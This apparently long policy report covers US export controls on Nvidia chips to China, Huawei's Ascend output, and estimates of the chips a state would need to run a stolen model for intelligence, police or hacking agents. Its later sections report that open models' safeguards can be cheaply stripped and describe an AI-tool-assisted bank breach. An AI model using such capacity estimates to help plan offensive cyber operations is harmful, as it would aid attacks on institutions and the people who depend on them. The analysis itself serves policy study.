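| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | FP8 speed | Decode limit for one request | Prefill of 100,000 tokens |
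|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1.98 PFLOPS | 70 tokens a second | 5 seconds |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.30 PFLOPS | 83 tokens a second | 32 seconds |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1.98 PFLOPS | 100 tokens a second | 5 seconds |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 1 PFLOPS | 83 tokens a second | 10 seconds |

The H20 can therefore decode about 19% faster than the H100, and it has a fifth more memory for users' conversations. This advantage disappears in very large batches. At about 96 billion operations per token, the H20's arithmetic speed limits it to 3,100 tokens a second across all users, compared with about 20,000 for the H100. The H20 is slow at prefill and does best with long conversations and moderate numbers of users, where it spends most of its time reading the KV cache.

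The H20 is worse still at training. If Nvidia's older chips delivered 45% of their 16-bit peak over a whole run, as Cunningham's estimate implies for the GB300, 50,000 H20s would take about 77 days to complete a training run of Kimi K3's size, longer than the 45 days for the same number of 950DTs. The same number of H200s would take about 11 days. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory, which makes it strong at both training and serving, so some arguments about the H20 don't apply to it.

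### The licences, from April 2025 to January 2026

On 9 April 2025 American officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed. In mid-July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. The following month the administration agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue.

At the end of July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Chinese officials pressed companies not to order it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. By then Washington was issuing licences, and Beijing was the bigger obstacle. Huang still blamed American policy that month when he said Nvidia had gone from 95% of the Chinese market to nothing, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously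 said about China*.

In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)). Under a rule published on 15 January 2026, officials review such sales case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s, which covers the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X but not Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

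Financial Express (2026) lists several conditions in the rule. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers for domestic use, and exports may not take production capacity away from American buyers. A third party must test the chips in the United States, and buyers must screen their own customers.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs under 21 licence applications, out of more than 3.4 million requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published these figures in November, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba had asked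 for about 950,000.

McGuire called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips were for companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). The timing weakens this criticism a little. Business Today points out that only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when officials approved the licences. Tencent accounts for 17% of the approved chips. The Pentagon added the other three companies in February, withdrew them, and relisted them in June.

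Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress on 14 July that the number of H200s shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong was "trivial" (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Most of the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted as shipped to China in the first half of 2026 therefore can't have been licensed H200s. They were presumably older or weaker products, or chips that arrived by other routes.

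In early November, sources told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, covering all chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20. In the previous quarter, such sales were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or at most about $1 billion. At $25,000 to $30,000 per H200, the two quarters' sales would amount to at most about 140,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion to $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the sales, the sources may have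 overestimated the stock, or some of the chips may have come through other sellers.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had already largely refused delivery (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

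American politics may also have played a part. Huang had resigned days earlier over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US is investigating for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Both companies deny wrongdoing. Huang returned 11 days after resigning, at Trump's urging, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The licences remain in place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. Two weeks later, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing with Huang, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

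### The November rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips abroad, which American rules appeared to allow. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

The Commerce Department's new rule covers this kind of renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

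The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit applies to access at one site or across several linked sites, including through intermediaries. It also covers chips already installed abroad if their operator starts renting them out this way (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Suppliers also need licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the supplier meets reporting requirements. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, are exempt (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

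Twelve million TPP is the computing power of about 750 H200s. At the efficiency assumed earlier, they would need about two years for a training run of Kimi K3's size. But their combined memory of about 106 TB could hold dozens of copies of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters at 8 bits. The threshold therefore blocks large training runs much more effectively than serving a few thousand users.

The rule also repeats the weakness that led to the H20, because it counts only arithmetic performance and not memory bandwidth. About 5,000 H20s have the same total TPP as 750 H200s, roughly 12 million, but over five times the memory bandwidth. The H20s might not count at all, since the rule covers chips above the 2023 thresholds and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below them.

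The rule may not survive a legal challenge. Under earlier official guidance, supplying computing power was a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it needed one. The Bureau now says that rules in force since 2023 already prohibited such rentals.

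If the rule holds, it may remove more computing power than the H200 licences offered. The investment bank Jefferies estimated the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA. That is several times the value of the Hong Kong stock, though Kress said other customers would buy the chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

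### Imported chips compared with Huawei's output

The next table converts several quantities of Nvidia chips into H100-equivalents, by arithmetic speed and by memory bandwidth, and compares them with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production.

| Chips | By arithmetic | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million H20s | 150,000 | 1.2 million |
| 200,000 H200s | 200,000 | 290,000 |
| 600,000 H200s (reported Hong Kong stock) | 600,000 | 860,000 |
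| 879,868 H200s (all approved chips, counted as H200s) | 880,000 | 1.26 million |
| 3.4 million H200s (all requested chips, counted as H200s) | 3.4 million | 4.9 million |
| Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends of 2026 | 880,000 | 1.15 million |

A million H20s, about as many as analysts expected Nvidia to deliver in China in 2024, would match the memory bandwidth of all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 but add only a sixth as much arithmetic. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about three-quarters of the Ascends' bandwidth. That is slightly more bandwidth than all of Huawei's HBM-equipped chips have combined, since the 950PRs account for 360,000 of Huawei's total. The approved chips would have roughly doubled China's new supply for serving, and the full number requested would have increased it about fivefold. Both figures would be a little higher in practice, because AMD's MI325X has 6 TB/s of bandwidth.

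The H200 would also suit a stolen model better than these ratios suggest. The previous section estimated that about 1,600 Blackwells could do the work of 16,000 Ascends running a poorly ported model. Those 1,600 Blackwells have about as much bandwidth as 2,700 H200s and about as much 8-bit arithmetic throughput as 3,600. A company that received 10,000 H200s therefore has more than enough for that job. Its engineers would still have to convert a model stored in NVFP4, because Hopper chips have no 4-bit floating-point arithmetic.

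### The arguments over sales

In written remarks to House lawmakers on 1 December 2026, Huang repeated his argument that a ban would spur Chinese chipmakers, and said that the United States must not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". He has also said that selling American chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the same case in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to the American technology stack, which in practice means CUDA. Kessler said in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Supporters add that the money should go to American companies rather than Huawei, and that the chips are old. The H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest line.

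In late July 2025 twenty national-security specialists and former officials, including the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, wrote to Lutnick asking him to stop sales of the H20. They argued that the H20 beat the H100 at inference, and that inference was driving the progress of reasoning models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* made a similar case. Others doubt that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese "are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another", so sales would only help them in the meantime. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, told Huang that he had raised Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk.

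**Dependence on CUDA.** Chinese companies clearly want to keep using Nvidia chips. By late October an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. But the argument for sales assumes that these companies decide what they buy. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and restricted the H200 in 2026, each time after Washington had allowed the sale, apparently because its officials agree with Huang that imports would slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers. American policy therefore has little chance of creating the dependence he hopes for.

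**Huawei's revenue.** As long as Huawei can't meet demand, imported chips take few orders from it, but they could still lower its prices. A cut of 50,000 yuan on each of 320,000 950DTs would cost the company about 16 billion yuan ($2.4 billion). A large supply of H200s would also give Chinese labs less reason to help fix Huawei's software. This seems the strongest form of the argument for sales, but it too depends on Beijing letting the chips in.

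The H200 is old by American standards, but it has 20% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, and about twice the arithmetic speed. At the unofficial server price, it costs about 156,000 yuan per TB/s of bandwidth, compared with 63,000 for the 950DT. The server price includes other parts, but a gap that large suggests that buyers are also paying for faster arithmetic and CUDA.

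**Memory.** Each H200 carries six stacks of HBM3E, so the 600,000 in Hong Kong contain about 3.6 million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million in 2026, most of them slower. The United States bans exports of HBM sold separately but has licensed nearly 900,000 chips that contain it. Opponents of these sales are right that they would relieve China's worst shortage, and neither Huang nor Kessler answers this directly.

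Opponents of selling the H20 worried that imported inference chips would free better chips for training. With the H200, Beijing has tried to do the reverse. The Information reported in July that officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference first. If an H200 cluster is as efficient as Cunningham's estimate implies for the GB300, one H200 does the training work of about four 950DTs. So 200,000 H200s would be worth about 800,000 950DTs in training, two and a half times the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Beijing can use the American licences to import chips for training, where Ascends are weakest, while protecting the market for Chinese chips in inference, where Ascends do best.

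Too few H200s have arrived to properly test either side's main prediction. So far, the chips have neither made Chinese labs more dependent on Nvidia nor given China a large boost.

### A successor to the H20?

Chinese companies have also ordered a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, far more chips than the H200 licences covered. The cards' combined list price was over $35 billion, or about $12,000 each. Their value for serving large models depends mainly on memory. If Nvidia delivers them and Beijing lets them in, 3 million cards would add as much memory bandwidth as 450,000 H100s, or about two-fifths of Huawei's 2026 output, for every 0.5 TB/s of bandwidth per card.

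## How many chips a state needs for intelligence and military uses

A Chinese agency that wanted a stolen model to read intercepted documents, assist its staff or run a thousand hacking agents would need roughly a hundred to a few thousand Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026. The state would need hundreds of thousands only if it ran a very large number of agents on a model that takes a lot of compute to run. These estimates of need rest on assumed workloads, because nobody has published how many chips China's military and intelligence services use.

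### The calculation

The number of chips follows from a short formula:

chips = tokens needed per day × cost factor ÷ tokens one chip delivers per day

For the last term, the best starting point is Cunningham's estimate that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could serve 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, counting input and output. That is about 190 to 300 million tokens per chip a day. The total is 45% to 70% of his theoretical figure of 6.9 trillion, so the range already allows for idle time.

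The cost factor is 1 for a model of V4 Pro's size that engineers have tuned for Ascend. A stolen model would probably have a higher factor. If it needed 1.7 times as much computation per token, and the version ported to Ascend reached only a third of the tuned speed, the factor would be about five.

**Reading documents.** Ten million documents a day, at 2,000 tokens (roughly three pages) each, come to 20 billion tokens. That takes 67 chips if each processes 300 million tokens a day, or 103 if each processes 194 million.

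**Assisting staff.** If 200,000 officials each use 200,000 tokens a day, the total is 40 billion tokens, which takes 130 to 210 chips. That allowance is generous, since it would cover a couple of book-length files and dozens of questions for each official.

**Running agents.** An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without pause writes 4.3 million a day. If it also reads 50 tokens for each one it writes, it processes about 220 million a day, which is roughly what one chip can process. A thousand such agents therefore need 730 to 1,140 chips.

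| Workload | Tokens a day | Chips for a model like V4 Pro | Chips for a model five times as costly | Costlier model's share of 2026 Ascend output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million documents | 20 billion | 70–100 | 330–520 | 0.02–0.03% |
| 200,000 staff | 40 billion | 130–210 | 670–1,030 | 0.04–0.07% |
| 1,000 agents | 220 billion | 730–1,140 | 3,700–5,700 | 0.2–0.4% |
| 100,000 agents | 22 trillion | 73,000–114,000 | 370,000–570,000 | 24–38% |

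Huawei is expected to make about 4,100 Ascend chips a day in 2026. The first three workloads together would take about a third of a day's output with the model that needs less compute, and less than two days' output with the one that needs more. Running a hundred thousand agents on the more compute-intensive model would take three to four and a half months' output.

The shares in the table are a little misleading for agents, because half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which decode slowly. Running 100,000 agents on the less demanding model would occupy 23% to 36% of the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate. Running them on the more demanding model would take more 950DTs than Huawei will make this year.

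### Caching could cut the agent figures tenfold

The figures in the agent rows are probably too high, because most of an agent's input is its own history, which the KV cache already holds. DeepSeek reportedly gets 97.2% of its input from the cache.

A second estimate uses DeepSeek's reported speeds for the 950DT. Running the smaller V4.1 Flash, one chip reads 26,030 new tokens a second or writes about 6,800. A thousand agents write 50,000 tokens a second, which takes about seven chips. They also read 2.5 million tokens a second, but at DeepSeek's cache hit rate only 70,000 of those are new, which takes about three more chips. So about ten chips could serve the thousand agents if they ran the small model at full speed.

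Cunningham's theoretical figures imply that a fleet serves V4 Flash about 3.5 times as fast as V4 Pro. With that factor and his allowance for idle time, a thousand agents on a model like V4 Pro would need 50 to 80 chips, compared with the original estimate of 730 to 1,140. Without caching, the same method gives 520 to 800 chips, so most of the difference comes from caching.

A hundred thousand agents would then need 5,000 to 8,000 chips, or 25,000 to 39,000 with a model that needs five times as much compute. This second estimate relies on second-hand speeds measured on one model, and it assumes the agency has a cache system as good as DeepSeek's. The two estimates are best treated as the ends of a range. The document row hardly changes, because intercepted text is mostly new and caching helps little with it.

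### What the sum leaves out

Both estimates assume that the operator keeps its chips busy and that users accept ordinary speeds. In Huawei's 2025 tests, raising each user's speed from about 20 tokens a second to 67 cut a 910C's total output by more than 70%. A batch of intercepted emails can be processed overnight, but an air-defence commander needs answers quickly, and a service running at the higher speed might need three or four times as many chips to generate text.

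Demand is also uneven. If the 200,000 officials did all their work in eight hours, the service would need up to three times the average capacity, though Cunningham's range already allows for some unevenness. Short military tasks are a more extreme case. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a DeepSeek-powered system evaluated 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, according to Taiwan News, summarising a Reuters report. Reuters could not verify the claim. If each scenario took 1,000 tokens, the job would take 10 million tokens, a small fraction of one chip's daily work. But finishing it in 48 seconds would take 60 to 90 chips, which might then sit idle until the next request.

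In a crisis, every department might ask for computing capacity at once. The state could borrow commercial chips, and DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends alone could run 14,000 to 22,000 of the agents described above, even without caching. But the borrowed chips would be in civilian data centres, on networks that staff would have to clear for secret material. Moving a stolen model there would also expose the weights to more people.

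Separate classified networks could raise the total more than anything else on this list. A data centre that serves 200,000 people from one pool needs a couple of hundred chips. If the same people worked at 50 sites that couldn't share a network, each site would need a full copy of the model, however few people used it. The weights of a model like V4 Pro fill at least 13 chips, so 50 sites would need at least 650. With 128 chips per site, DeepSeek's smallest efficient arrangement, the total would be 6,400. With a 384-chip supernode at each site, it would be 19,200, which is about 90 to 140 times the pooled requirement but only 1.3% of Huawei's 2026 output.

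Units in the field may have no data centre. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that drives itself at 50 km/h on combat-support missions and runs on DeepSeek, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). A model on a vehicle has to be small enough for the computer on board, so a stolen frontier model could reach such a unit only over a radio link or as a smaller model distilled from it. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) describes a Chinese military paper that overlooks this limit, claiming that DeepSeek's model can run on drones because it is about an eighth the size of GPT-4. If GPT-4 has the 1.8 trillion parameters that press reports gave it, an eighth would still be about 225 billion, or 225 GB at 8 bits. Some experts at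 a Chinese army academy think R1 is too big for small autonomous platforms and recommend V3 as the compact alternative, although V3 is the same size.

### What the Chinese military and police are buying

The public evidence consists mostly of procurement notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. It concentrates on command, communications, surveillance and targeting. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) extends that review with newer notices, many of which name particular models.

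Two House committees cited further notices in a joint investigation of Chinese models in November 2026, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The table lists the most detailed notices from both sources.

| Date | What the notice asked for | Models named | Chips named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a rented supercomputer | none reported | Nvidia V100 or A100 | McFaul and Bresnick |
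| October 2024 | a model for an office network | GLM | none reported | IANS |
| March 2025 | a range for cyber training, in Anhui | DeepSeek and others | none reported | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | 16 Nvidia H100s | McFaul and Bresnick |
| July 2025 | a server for simulations | none reported | Nvidia H20 | McFaul and Bresnick |
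| August 2025 | translation, document writing, flight-path analysis | DeepSeek | none reported | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | servers for a command information system | Qwen, DeepSeek | none reported | IANS |
| May 2026 | software and agents on a network without internet | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | none reported | IANS |

These tasks resemble the first two worked cases, reading and assisting, more than a large population of agents. The cyber range is the closest to an offensive use. Its notice called for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and the House committees found both phrases in a notice of 10 July, so the two notices may cover stages of one project. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

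Only the May 2025 request specifies both models and a number of chips. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes 70 GB, which fits on a single H100 with little room to spare. Sixteen H100s would be far more than one research group needs just to ask that model questions, so the laboratory probably wanted to fine-tune it or run other calculations too. Sixteen chips is still far fewer than in the worked cases.

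Chinese-made chips appear in procurement records mostly through contractors. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of notices for tools built on DeepSeek in six months of 2025, on a procurement platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company whose computing systems use mainly Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend chips. The company has defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan. At January 2026 prices, 50 million yuan spent entirely on chips would buy about 550 Ascend 910Cs, enough to run a model of V4 Pro's size for a large ministry.

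Sunny Cheung, the Jamestown fellow who analysed the notices, told Reuters that the PLA was increasingly turning to contractors who claim to use only domestic hardware. Reuters could not independently confirm this or check all the tenders, but its own review of notices and patents found that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei chips (Taipei Times (2025)). McFaul and Bresnick also say that many notices require domestic technology.

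The police seem to be at an earlier stage. According to the Jamestown Foundation, they are testing DeepSeek for integrating case files, writing incident reports and analysing surveillance video. Most of this is still in pilots, and local bureaus use it mainly for drafting documents. If two million officers each used 50,000 tokens a day on that kind of work, the force would need 330 to 520 chips to run a model like V4 Pro.

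The PLA still wants Nvidia's chips. In its annual report of November 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, said that Beijing was trying to get round US controls because Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan chips trail American ones (AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026)). The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) reports that PLA-linked units sought A100s, H100s, H800s and H200s between 2019 and 2025 for cyber security, nuclear simulation and AI development. According to The Decoder, Reuters also found 35 military-linked patent filings that mention Nvidia hardware.

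Known counts of these chips are small. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, reviewed Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes, some with ties to the military or intelligence services, had bought at least 56 restricted American chips for about 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). That is fewer than the 72 in one of Nvidia's standard racks. The contracts would not include secret purchases or rented chips, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

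Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo argues that the company's chips make little difference because China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" (DroneXL (2025)). He has an interest in saying so, but the worked cases support his claim for serving language models. They don't cover other military computing. Nuclear simulation, for example, usually needs 64-bit arithmetic, which the A100 and H100 do well but which matters little for running a stolen model. A laboratory may also prefer Nvidia for a small project because its researchers know CUDA.

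McFaul and Bresnick see a different link between American chips and the PLA. The PLA buys models that commercial labs such as DeepSeek have trained, often on Nvidia hardware, so they argue that slowing those labs would eventually slow the PLA too. This argument is strong for open Chinese models but much weaker for stolen ones. They also concede that they can't tell from their documents how much the PLA uses American chips.

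### Does the advantage come from volume?

The worked cases should reassure a Chinese planner only if a few thousand chips are enough to matter. The objection is that they are not, because the gain from AI depends on how many systems a state can run. Heim's comparison of AI systems to remote employees applies to hacking too. The side with more chips can run more agents to look for flaws in an opponent's networks, and the opponent needs about as many agents to find and repair those flaws first. On this view, China should not be reassured that it could easily run a thousand agents, because the United States could run a hundred thousand.

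Some intelligence work also takes a lot of computing in absolute terms. Reading a billion pages a day, at 500 tokens each, would take 1,700 to 2,600 chips with a model like V4 Pro. Video would take far more. If the police had a language model look at one image a second from each of a million cameras, at 250 tokens per image, it would process nearly 22 trillion tokens a day, the same as for 100,000 agents. In practice, a small model would pick out the few images worth a closer look, and China's surveillance systems did much of this before language models existed.

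Use across the whole economy would take even more chips, but how many depends heavily on what people do with the model. Suppose 200 million office workers each used 200,000 tokens a day. They would need 130,000 to 210,000 chips for a model like V4 Pro, and 670,000 to 1 million for a model that needs five times as much compute. If Huawei had no other customers, it could supply the first amount in a couple of months and the second in six to eight. One always-on agent for every ten of those workers would mean 20 million agents. Without caching, they would need 15 to 23 million chips, which is ten to fifteen years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. With caching, they would need about 1 to 1.6 million. Whether Chinese chips could support an economy full of agents may therefore depend more on caching than on the export rules.

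USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that widespread use of AI may not need much computing of this kind. Open models reduce the computing power that companies need to deploy AI, and factories that use them produce data that foreign rivals lack. If so, even successful controls on training might not stop China from gaining an advantage in manufacturing. The argument depends on small models being good enough, which is more likely for a factory inspecting parts than for an agency that has stolen a frontier model to get the best one available.

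Many important operations are small, which counts against the volume argument. Fifty agents working on one target for a week would need 40 to 60 chips, even without caching. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China describes an attack that did not require a stolen model. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

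The same report says that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. At the $17.60 an hour that DeepSeek says a 950DT earns, $5,000 pays for about 280 chip-hours, or twelve chips for a day. The report also says that an American developer found Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model that five months earlier its developer had judged too dangerous for general release. If Chinese open models are already that capable, a state has less reason to steal an American one for cyberattacks, though it would need the same number of chips.

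The reply seems right for espionage against a chosen target, for weapons research by a small team and for reading most intercepted text. It is weaker where two sides compete directly and the one with more attempts tends to win. This may be true of automated research and of searching all of an opponent's software for flaws, though even there a thousand extra agents might mostly repeat one another's work. Extra chips help more when the tasks are independent and easy to check.

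### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful measurement would be how the number of security flaws found grows with the number of agents. A government testing body could have 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of the same model attack identical practice networks, with a fixed number of tokens per copy, and count the distinct flaws they found. If a hundred times as many agents found only three times as many flaws, a modest number of chips would be enough for most purposes. If the number of flaws kept rising in proportion, the volume argument would be strong, and limits on chips would limit Chinese cyber operations as well as commerce. The test should also record how many of the tokens came from the cache, since that alone could change the number of chips needed tenfold.

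Better procurement records would show whether China plans to use these chips on a small or large scale. The notices published so far describe purchases of a few servers. A PLA tender for several supernodes, or a contract for tens of thousands of Ascends with one security ministry, would suggest that the state thinks it needs many chips. Secret orders won't appear on a public platform, but a large one might show up in the accounts of contractors such as 100 Trust or in longer waits for commercial buyers. Satellite pictures could help find a large new data centre. Cunningham's estimate for the CloudMatrix implies about 1.4 kW per chip, so 100,000 chips would draw about 140 MW. A few thousand chips would need only a few megawatts and could go unnoticed inside an ordinary government building.
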